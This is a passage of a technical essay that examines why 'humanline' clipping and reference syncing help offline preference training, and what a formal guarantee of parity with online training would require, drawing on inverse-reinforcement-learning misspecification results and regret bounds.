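In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) attribute the advantage to coverage, the extent to which the training data includes the answers a policy might generate. Suppose a fixed dataset ranks answer A above answer B. Training makes B less likely, but some of the freed probability may go to a bad answer C that nobody has scored. Offline training has no example to correct this, whereas a policy trained online will soon generate C and receive a low score for it.

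If coverage is the explanation, offline data should work best when they resemble the policy's own answers. The larger model's results fit this prediction, as humanline matched online training with one data source but fell ten points short with another. Liu and colleagues expect the same limitation under their own theory, so these results support both explanations. But coverage alone does not explain why the two humanline changes help, because they add no new answers to the dataset.

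*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), starts from the generation-verification gap, which means that on many tasks, such as sudoku, checking an answer is easier than producing one. On such tasks, a reward model has less to learn than a policy. Online training only has to search among policies that score well under this simple reward model, a much smaller set than all the policies offline training could produce.

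The humanline runs also relied on a checker. For instruction-following, ArmoRM had already scored answers from a copy of the same model. One pass through the 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes only about 313 steps, so the policy may never have moved far from the answers ArmoRM scored. In mathematics, the humanline run trained on its own answers, which were at most 64 steps old, and a program checked every new set. If this explanation is right, both runs kept much of what makes online training work.

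The online runs for instruction-following were not fully online. Liu and colleagues based them partly on the semi-online method in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which comes close to online results by sampling at intervals and uses no theory of perception. Each run used 12,288 prompts in rounds of 1,024, so the policy generated new answers only 12 times. If online training works with data a few dozen steps old, it is less surprising that somewhat older data can also work.

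### What updating the reference model does

At the start of each of those 12 rounds, Liu and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the current policy. In ordinary offline training, they kept the initial model as the reference throughout. The online and offline runs therefore differ in the age of both the data and the reference model, and either difference could explain the gap. Humanline syncing removes the difference in reference model age but not the difference in data age.

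A recent reference model helps for a reason that does not involve perception. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, study training in rounds. In round $k$, the policy maximizes

$$J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\pi_k$ is a reference model that stays fixed during the round. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly and $\beta$ is 1. With a fixed reference, the best it can reach is 40%, however long it trains. If developers replace the reference with the improved policy after each round, the share rises to 65% in the second round, 83% in the third and 97% in the fifth. The penalty then limits how fast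 the policy changes but not how far it can go.

DPO has a similar restriction. It pushes on each preference pair in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta g)$, where $g$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. With a fixed reference and $\beta$ at 0.1, this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.12 as $g$ rises from 0 to 20. Syncing the reference to the policy brings $g$ back near zero and restores the push. But training then keeps pushing on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, which may be one reason syncing makes training less stable.

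With a fixed reference, GRPO's clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it is a set percentage above its starting value. Liu and colleagues had to widen this limit from 15% to 50% for offline GRPO. If the reference is synced at every step, a 15% limit applies only to the change since the last update, so ten 15% increases in a row would make a token about four times as likely. GRPO gained more from humanline than DPO or KTO did, as one would expect if the fixed reference had been limiting its improvement.

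The ablations fit well with the explanation that the problem is a stale reference. Without syncing, performance was as bad as in ordinary offline training. Syncing alone produced most of the improvement, and it does not follow from the theory of distorted probabilities. Liu and colleagues had to add clipping to match online training. This also fits a stale reference, because clipping should then do little by itself and become useful once frequent syncing has made training less stable.

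Fresh data probably matter as well. With humanline GRPO, syncing every four steps worked as well as syncing at every step, but performance declined steadily as the interval grew. So replacing the reference about every 32 steps, as the online runs did, would probably not be enough for offline data.

Liu and colleagues argue that the way of syncing matters too, because the method that copies the policy after the update did much worse than humanline. But that method made a copy only every 1,024 steps, while humanline made one at every step, so the two differed in frequency as well as order. A single pass of 313 steps would end before the first copy. Unless the run made several passes, or the interval counts examples instead of steps, the method was the same as ordinary offline training. A fair test would use the same interval for both methods.

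Bai and colleagues also tested a method that periodically refreshes the reference model but does not use PPO's clip. It subtracts a bounded penalty for each token's movement away from the reference, and tokens that have moved far still affect training. On two small Qwen3 models and eight mathematics benchmarks, the method was more accurate than GRPO in all seven comparisons that used stale or reused data, by up to 2.6 percentage points. With fresh data, the two methods were about equally accurate.

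Humanline shows the same pattern of large gains offline and small gains online, as Liu and colleagues expected from their theory, but any successful correction for old data will help most when the data are old. Bai and colleagues' results show that the pattern is not specific to methods based on perception, although the comparison is indirect because they did not test humanline.

### Why clipping helps

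The usual explanation of clipping is that it prevents a few tokens from destabilizing training. Recent work on coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks, adds support for this explanation. Some of that work is on GLM-5, which Ethayarajh cites as an example of humanline in use, according to Chicago Booth.

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a similar technique with a different motive. Programming tasks vary greatly in length, so waiting for the slowest attempt would leave processors idle. The developers therefore run generation and training at the same time, so several versions of the model may contribute to one attempt. For each token, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability when the model wrote it. If the ratio is too high or too low, the token has no effect on training, whether its advantage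 is positive or negative.

This two-sided rule is closer to humanline clipping than to PPO's clip. *GLM-5* gives its purpose as "to prevent instabilities caused by extreme policy divergence". It compares the rule to IcePop, a technique from another team, and does not cite *Humanline* among its 63 references. The developers may still have known the paper, and the rule may work for reasons other than its stated purpose. But their use of the rule is evidence that it works on a large model, not that it works because of human perception.

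Another part of the same training process makes a perceptual explanation even harder to support. For reasoning tasks, the developers used IcePop to compare the probabilities that the text-generation program and the training program computed for the same token. They excluded tokens whose ratio fell outside 0.5 to 2, a range that is symmetric in logarithms like the humanline range. This ratio measures a mismatch between two pieces of software, so it cannot represent what a person gains from an answer. Small mismatches of this kind matter a great deal. When one component selected slightly different inputs from run to run, performance dropped drastically after only a few training steps.

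In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two-sided rule more directly on a 30-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while GRPO with the new rule trained stably. Accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, was 54.8% for ordinary GRPO just before the collapse and 70.8% with the rule. The new version also changes which probability goes in the denominator of the ratio, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of two-sided clipping. Hou was also a technical lead on GLM-5, so the experiment is not independent of that model.

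For coding, Hou and colleagues allowed ratios from 0.2 to 4.0, almost the same as Liu and colleagues' humanline range of 0.22 to 4.48, but they did not use a theory of perception to choose them. For mathematics, they allowed a quite different range, from 0.7 to 6.0. If the best range reflected how people perceive probability, one would have to explain why it differs between coding and mathematics when a program judges both.

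The humanline experiments do not single out a particular range either. The next table gives the results for DPO with syncing at every step.

| Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 4.5 | 23.33% |
| 0.22 | 4.5 | 24.82% |
| 0.37 | 4.5 | 24.37% |
| 0.37 | 7.4 | 22.55% |
| 0.37 | 20.1 | 23.98% |

The best and worst scores differ by 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Even with an upper limit of 20, which few tokens are likely to reach in one update, the score is less than a point below the best. If clipping is mainly a safeguard against extreme changes, the exact limits should matter little. The perceptual theory does not predict a particular range, so similar scores across ranges neither refute nor support it.

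Humanline clipping also performed as well as humanline sampling, the random rule that is closer to the derivation from prospect theory. If the gain came from imitating perception, one might expect sampling to do better, although its extra randomness could have hidden a small advantage.

Liu and colleagues used the perceptual theory to recommend two-sided clipping. They reasoned that clipping before the loss would include the human distortion more fully than PPO does. The results of Hou and colleagues suggest that this was good advice, but engineers concerned only with stability gave the same advice.

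### Gains in mathematics

Liu and colleagues suggest that a perceptual bias may help even in mathematics, where a program judges the answers, because the reasoning is expressed in human language. This cannot be the general reason clipping works, because clipping also helped in the original PPO experiments with simulated robots, which used no language. Language could still add to the benefit. To test this, researchers could train models on the same problems with the reasoning written either in ordinary sentences or in compact formal notation. They could then check whether humanline helps more with sentences.

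The results may also depend on the choice of model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that models from the Qwen2.5 family can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. Liu and colleagues used a small model from this family, so an improvement in its score does not prove that it learned from correct feedback, let alone from feedback shaped like human perception. Points for layout also made up a fifth of the total weight in their reward, so a model could earn more reward without solving more problems.

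Random rewards can change a model through clipping alone. Suppose a token has become 1.5 times as likely since sampling, and a coin toss decides whether its advantage is +1 or −1. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. PPO's clipping, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, removes the upward push and keeps the downward one, so the token's probability tends to fall even though the reward carries no information. Whether such changes raise or lower accuracy depends on the model's existing behavior. Any comparison of clipping rules on Qwen2.5 should therefore include runs with random rewards, and the same runs on another model family.

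Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's earlier training data, would make the two training methods more likely to score the same. Suppose Qwen2.5 had memorized the answers to 200 of the 500 test problems. Both methods would get those right, so a difference of 10 percentage points on the other 300 would shrink to 6 across all 500. Using problems published after the model's pretraining would avoid this.

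The mathematics result still has some value despite both concerns, because ordinary GRPO did significantly worse than the humanline variant with the same model, test and sampling schedule. Contamination cannot account for that difference, because both runs started from the same model. Something about the humanline changes helped, and the simplest possible explanation is that they made training respond more stably to old samples.

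### Experiments that would separate the theories

The easiest useful experiment would separate the effects of fresh data and a fresh reference model. Liu and colleagues already have runs in which both are old and runs in which both are recent, but two combinations are missing. One would train on the fixed dataset without humanline clipping but replace the reference model every 32 steps, exactly as in the online runs. The other would sample new answers every 32 steps but keep the initial model as the reference. Whichever change closed most of the gap between the existing runs would be the main cause of online training's advantage.

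Testing the perceptual theory itself requires varying perception, which researchers can do with simulated users. A program can assign each answer a known value and evaluate a whole policy as a user with a chosen weighting constant γ would. Suppose every answer from one policy is worth 0.14, while 10% of the answers from another are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A user who perceives probabilities accurately values the second policy at 0.10 and prefers the first, but a user with a γ of 0.61 treats the 10% chance as 18.6% and prefers the second.

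Researchers could train one policy with a loss built for accurate users and another with a loss built for users with a γ of 0.61, then have simulated users of both kinds evaluate both policies. The perceptual theory predicts that each kind of user will prefer the policy trained for them. If both kinds prefer the same policy, the loss helps for some other reason. The experiment would have to use a rule that contains γ, which humanline clipping does not. It would show only that the mechanism can work, because real users may have a different γ from the simulated ones.

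**A reversed distortion** would test whether the direction of the human bias matters. People give rare outcomes too much weight, so the reversed rule would give them too little. In the earlier example of two tokens at 90% and 10%, a γ of 0.61 raised the rarer one to 21%. The reversed rule would use a power of 1.64 (1 divided by 0.61) and lower it to under 3%. Both versions should exclude the same share of tokens and change the policy by the same amount per step, so that neither has an advantage in stability. If they perform equally well, the benefit does not come from resembling human perception.

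If the reversed version does worse, exploration could also be the reason. Giving rare answers more weight makes a policy explore more, which can help whether or not people misperceive anything. This experiment therefore needs to be combined with the simulated users. If the human-like version also does better for simulated users who perceive probabilities accurately, exploration is the more likely explanation.

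A simple version of the test changes only the sampling temperature and needs no new loss function. The online runs used a temperature of 0.7, which distorts probabilities in the opposite direction from human perception. If training data should follow perceived probabilities, raising the temperature above 1 should improve online training, at least until the answers become incoherent. A modest first experiment would compare 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2.

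The most demanding test would be to measure γ in people who read a model's answers, use it to predict the best clipping range, and publish the prediction before training. The current theory takes the range as given, so Liu and colleagues would first need a formula that calculates the range from a measured γ.

They would also need a more sensitive benchmark. At the precision of the existing results, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two ranges would take more than 22,000 prompts instead of 805. A more practical test would be to find two groups of readers whose γ differs clearly and predict which of two ranges each group will prefer. A theory based only on stability gives no reason to expect the groups to prefer different ranges.

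## What a formal guarantee would require

Liu and colleagues found that humanline training matched online training in a small number of comparisons. To turn this regularity into a guarantee, someone would have to prove a statement about every dataset of a certain kind:

$$\big|\,U(\pi_D) - U(\pi_{\text{on}})\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every dataset } D \text{ in the class } \mathcal{D}.$$

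$\pi_D$ is the policy that humanline training produces from dataset $D$, $\pi_{\text{on}}$ is the policy that online training produces from the same initial model, and $U$ is a policy's utility to its users. The margin $\varepsilon$ is fixed in advance and is unrelated to the clipping limit. Because training involves chance, the theorem would also need a probability, such as "in at least 95% of training runs".

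No existing result has this form. Liu and colleagues prove propositions about the distribution of training samples and the rejection of tokens, but none about the final utility of a policy after training.

### The premises of a parity theorem

The class $\mathcal{D}$ would need a stricter definition than the one Liu and colleagues suggest, which is that the answers be sufficiently probable under the initial model. A dataset of highly probable answers would meet that definition even if a software error had swapped the winners and losers, and it would train the model to prefer the worse answers. A dataset with one preference pair copied 10,000 times could also meet it. The definition must also cover the accuracy of the labels and the variety of the answers.

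The remaining premises fall into two groups. Let $S(\pi)$ be the average score a reward model gives a policy's answers, on the same scale as $U$, and let $e(\pi) = U(\pi) - S(\pi)$ be the amount by which the score misses the true utility. Then

$$U(\pi_D) - U(\pi_{\text{on}}) = \big[S(\pi_D) - S(\pi_{\text{on}})\big] + \big[e(\pi_D) - e(\pi_{\text{on}})\big].$$

A mathematical proof could bound the difference between two policies' scores, but the difference in the reward model's errors on them can only be measured. For example, the humanline policy might score 0.02 below the online policy, while the reward model overrates the humanline policy by 0.01 and the wordier online policy by 0.06. The humanline policy would then be better for people by 0.03, despite its lower score.

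| Premise | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The answers are probable and varied enough | A calculation on the dataset, once the theorem sets thresholds |
| Training comes close to the minimum of its loss | Proof for simple models, repeated runs for large networks |
| A policy near that minimum scores almost as well as the online policy | Proof |
| The scores reflect the value of answers to people | Measurement |
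| People distort a model's probabilities as they distort the odds of gambles | Measurement |
| What a person gains from an answer is its surprisal | Measurement |

The last two premises matter only if the theorem uses prospect theory to define utility. Any version of the theorem must connect scores to value, which is difficult because researchers usually infer value from people's choices, and people make systematic mistakes.

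### Inferring what biased people want

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what someone wants from what they do, which requires the observer to assume how wants lead to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could instead learn this link from behaviour. They call the link a planner, which takes a reward function and returns an action for every situation, so it contains all of a person's rationality and bias.

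Suppose a reader always chooses a long answer over a short one. At least three explanations fit:

| Reader | Value of long answer | Value of short answer | Way of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the better answer |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse answer |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the long answer out of habit |

A developer who wants to help should give the rational reader long answers and the anti-rational reader short ones. Watching a thousand more choices would not show which reader it is, because all three readers would choose the long answer every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Their proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data of the same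 kind cannot help.

This ignorance can harm the reader. If the developer always supplies long answers, an anti-rational reader loses 1 each time. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 0.5 for either reader, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that every policy risks at least half the largest possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the anti-rational reader, however far-fetched it may seem, or the indifferent one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. The programs for the rational and anti-rational readers differ by only two minus signs, so their lengths are almost equal. The program for the indifferent reader needs only a description of the behaviour and a reward of zero. No explanation can be much shorter,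 because any planner and reward that fit the behaviour contain enough information to generate it.

A realistic explanation is probably longer. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

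Another very short explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. Standard reward models come close to this assumption because they have no term for systematic errors.

To decide between the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and cannot get these from behaviour alone. One such assumption is that people choose well in easy cases. This rules out the anti-rational reader, who would pick the worse answer however easy the choice. Another is that a considered statement is better evidence than a hurried click. The observer could then ask the reader whether length matters and give the answer more weight than the clicks.

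Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Knowing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's confidence would reveal her motive, provided the observer has correctly identified what each part of her reasoning refers to.

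Researchers can still measure biases. Tversky and Kahneman could measure them in gambles because nobody disputes that more money is better. For text, researchers could use a similarly uncontroversial standard, such as whether code runs. A parity theorem built on such a standard would cover only the answers to which the standard applies.

### How errors in the human model spread

Any assumption about how people choose will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much such a small error distorts the inferred reward, and proves both a pessimistic and an optimistic result.

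The pessimistic result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behavior almost exactly matches the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing how likely the person is to take exactly the observed actions, down to the last decimal place. Those actions are such a tiny part of the range that the model is still almost right overall. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

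The optimistic result limits the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\text{KL}.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and KL is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which, roughly, excludes people who become less likely to choose an option as it gets better.

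In the earlier example, raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so the inferred reward gap is 0.41 when the true gap is 0. The divergence between a 60:40 and a 50:50 split is 0.020. This example assumes that the bias always acts like an extra 0.41 in reward for the longer answer. If true gaps never exceed 1, $c$ is 0.16 and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.50, not far above the actual error of 0.41. If gaps can reach 3, $c$ falls to 0.03 and the allowed error rises to 1.14, because the exact size of a gap is hard to infer from near-unanimous choices.

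Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with simulated biases and with 10 people playing a lunar-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of a program trained to imitate the players, whereas someone modelling real raters doesn't know which changes would make the model more accurate.

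A parity theorem would also need to relate error in the reward to loss of utility. Hong and colleagues deliberately avoided this step because, in some environments, a small error in the reward can cause a large loss of utility.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an error in the human model is harmless exactly when the person acts as the model would predict for another reward function equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand, for instance because it ranks all policies the same way. When the reward concerns single answers, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or giving every answer to a prompt the same bonus doesn't change the ranking.

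Suppose raters are less decisive than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and choose as if every gap between answers were half its true size. The reward model then ranks the answers correctly but learns gaps that are half as large as they should be. Training on them has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves in the right direction but stays closer to the reference model. A bias toward length, by contrast, is harmful because it reverses the ranking whenever the shorter answer is better by less than 0.41.

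In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They sound much less hopeful than Hong and colleagues, partly because they measure errors differently. Under the ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues use, reward gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 between two answers are nearly identical even though they reverse the ranking, while gaps of 1 and 100 are far apart even though the ranking is the same. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

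Their distance does not depend on the overall size of the rewards, so a large error by this measure can do people very little harm if all the answers are almost equally good. The pessimistic conclusion therefore does not rule out a parity theorem stated in terms of utility, but it means that an approximately correct model of raters is not enough by itself.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) finds that an irrational person sometimes reveals more about their reward than a rational one, if their irrationality is modelled correctly. Suppose a distant café is worth 10 to someone, and a nearby one is worth an unknown amount below 10. A rational person always walks to the distant café, so their choice reveals nothing more about the nearby one's value. A short-sighted person who values the distant café at only 5 will stop at the nearby one if it is worth more than that, so their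 choice shows whether its value is above or below 5.

Reward models already benefit from raters' mistakes. A rater who never made a mistake would show which answer is better but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often a rater makes mistakes also shows the size of the gap. This inference works only if the formula correctly describes the rater's mistakes.

### A guarantee for greedy alignment

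Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a guarantee for a standard form of online training. In each round, the policy generates two or more answers to a prompt and a person picks one. The learner refits the reward model to all choices so far, then updates the policy with the usual penalty on drift. "Greedy" means the learner uses its current estimate without deliberately exploring.

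The theorem measures regret, the value lost by using the answer that the reward model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. It needs these assumptions:

- The true reward is among the functions the learner can fit, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula (or its extension to more than two answers).
- The set of candidate functions is compact, so a finite number of them can approximate all the others.
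- Under every candidate function, the best answer to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin.
- The learner always finds the function that fits the data best.

Because of the margin, a reward function either picks the best answers or causes at least some minimum amount of regret. Any function that causes regret must also predict people's choices measurably worse than the true one. The penalty on drift ensures that the policy keeps sampling all kinds of answers, so evidence against wrong functions keeps accumulating, and the chance that one still fits best shrinks exponentially. If this chance were $0.9^t$ in round $t$, the expected number of rounds with a wrong function would be only 9, however long training went on. For the actual procedure, Kang proves that

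$$\text{total regret} \le \Delta_{\max}\left(1 + \left\lceil\frac{\log(2N)}{h}\right\rceil + \frac{1}{e^{h}-1}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss from one wrong pick, $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole set, and $h$ measures how quickly comparisons rule out wrong functions. The number of rounds does not appear, so total regret stays bounded forever. For offline training on answers from the reference model, Kang proves that expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

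The bound can be enormous. In one example, answers come in pairs, rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$, and there are a million candidate functions. Every wrong function has an average prediction loss at least 0.1 higher than the true one. The theorem then improves on the trivial limit of a wrong pick in every round only after about 4 billion comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, it takes more than $10^{40}$. So the theorem shows that regret eventually stops growing, but not that it stops soon enough to explain why these methods work well in practice.

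Kang's simulation had six possible answers and used a formula to generate both the true rewards and the Bradley–Terry choices. Over 50 runs at each of three penalty settings, regret per round fell nearly to zero well before round 100. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than one inversely proportional to the amount of data.

Kang acknowledges that the simulation does not meet every assumption. The learner's set of functions includes one that gives all six answers the same reward, which violates the margin condition, and the fitting procedure is not exact. The true reward did have a margin, but only because Kang's program generated random problems until it found one, the 47th, in which the best answer led by at least 0.2 for each of 20,000 prompts.

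If a margin is uncommon with six answers, it is harder to justify for a language model, which can write the same answer with or without a comma. Kang defends the condition by arguing that people cannot reliably detect very small differences. This is reasonable, but the theorem would then have to treat near-identical answers as the same answer.

### Bradley–Terry as an assumption

The most important assumption for human bias is about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts those choices, so researchers can test it. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score gap is 1 for each pair. The gap between A and C is then 2, so raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they preferred C to A instead, that would refute the formula.

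A further assumption is that the fitted reward measures an answer's value to people, and no test of this kind can check it. Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.2, but the raters' bias adds 0.41 to the long one. They will choose the long answer 55% of the time, just as the formula predicts when the long answer is better by 0.21. Kang's theorem still applies, but to the wrong reward. The learner soon selects the long answer every time, and its measured regret is zero. Yet each long answer is worse for people by 0.2, a loss of 200 over a thousand prompts, and more data will not reduce that loss.

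A theorem can guarantee that a model learns what raters choose without guaranteeing that it learns what benefits them. Kang extends the analysis to more general preferences, which describes raters' choices more flexibly but still doesn't address whether those choices benefit them.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) extends the result to users with different tastes. The model learns a set of features shared by all users and how much each user values them. Regret stays bounded if the users' tastes are varied enough to reveal every feature that could change the best answer. Otherwise, regret grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class. For instance, if all the users care only about accuracy, the model can't learn about a feature such as warmth from their choices. A theorem about a weighting constant γ fitted to each user might need a similar condition. Every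 user in Kang's model still chooses by the same formula, so biases can't be distinguished from tastes.

### What such theorems are good for

These theorems are useful because they show researchers what to test. Before Kang's analysis, it was not obvious that the margin between the best answer and the next best might matter so much. Anyone who doubts the theorem can now measure that margin, or have raters compare three answers in pairs and check the 88% figure. Hong and colleagues similarly show when better models of people should lead to better rewards.

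The argument against formal guarantees is that readers may remember the guarantee and forget its conditions. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when log-concavity fails could result in "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". A proof can make a false assumption more dangerous, because developers may stop looking for the failures it seems to rule out.

The same disagreement occurs in a wider debate about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves a system meets the specification within that model. Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that a proof about a model is not a strong guarantee about the physical world. The proposal states its guarantees relative to the world model, so the main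 dispute is whether anyone can build a model good enough for the proof to matter.

A parity theorem faces the same difficulty with its model of people. Researchers could limit the risk by proving only that the two policies get similar reward-model scores, and reporting separately how far those scores differ from users' judgements. Suppose the proof limits the difference in scores to 0.02, while a user study can only limit the difference in errors to 0.09. Users' judgements of the two policies would then differ by at most 0.11, and a larger study would lower that limit far more than a tighter proof would.
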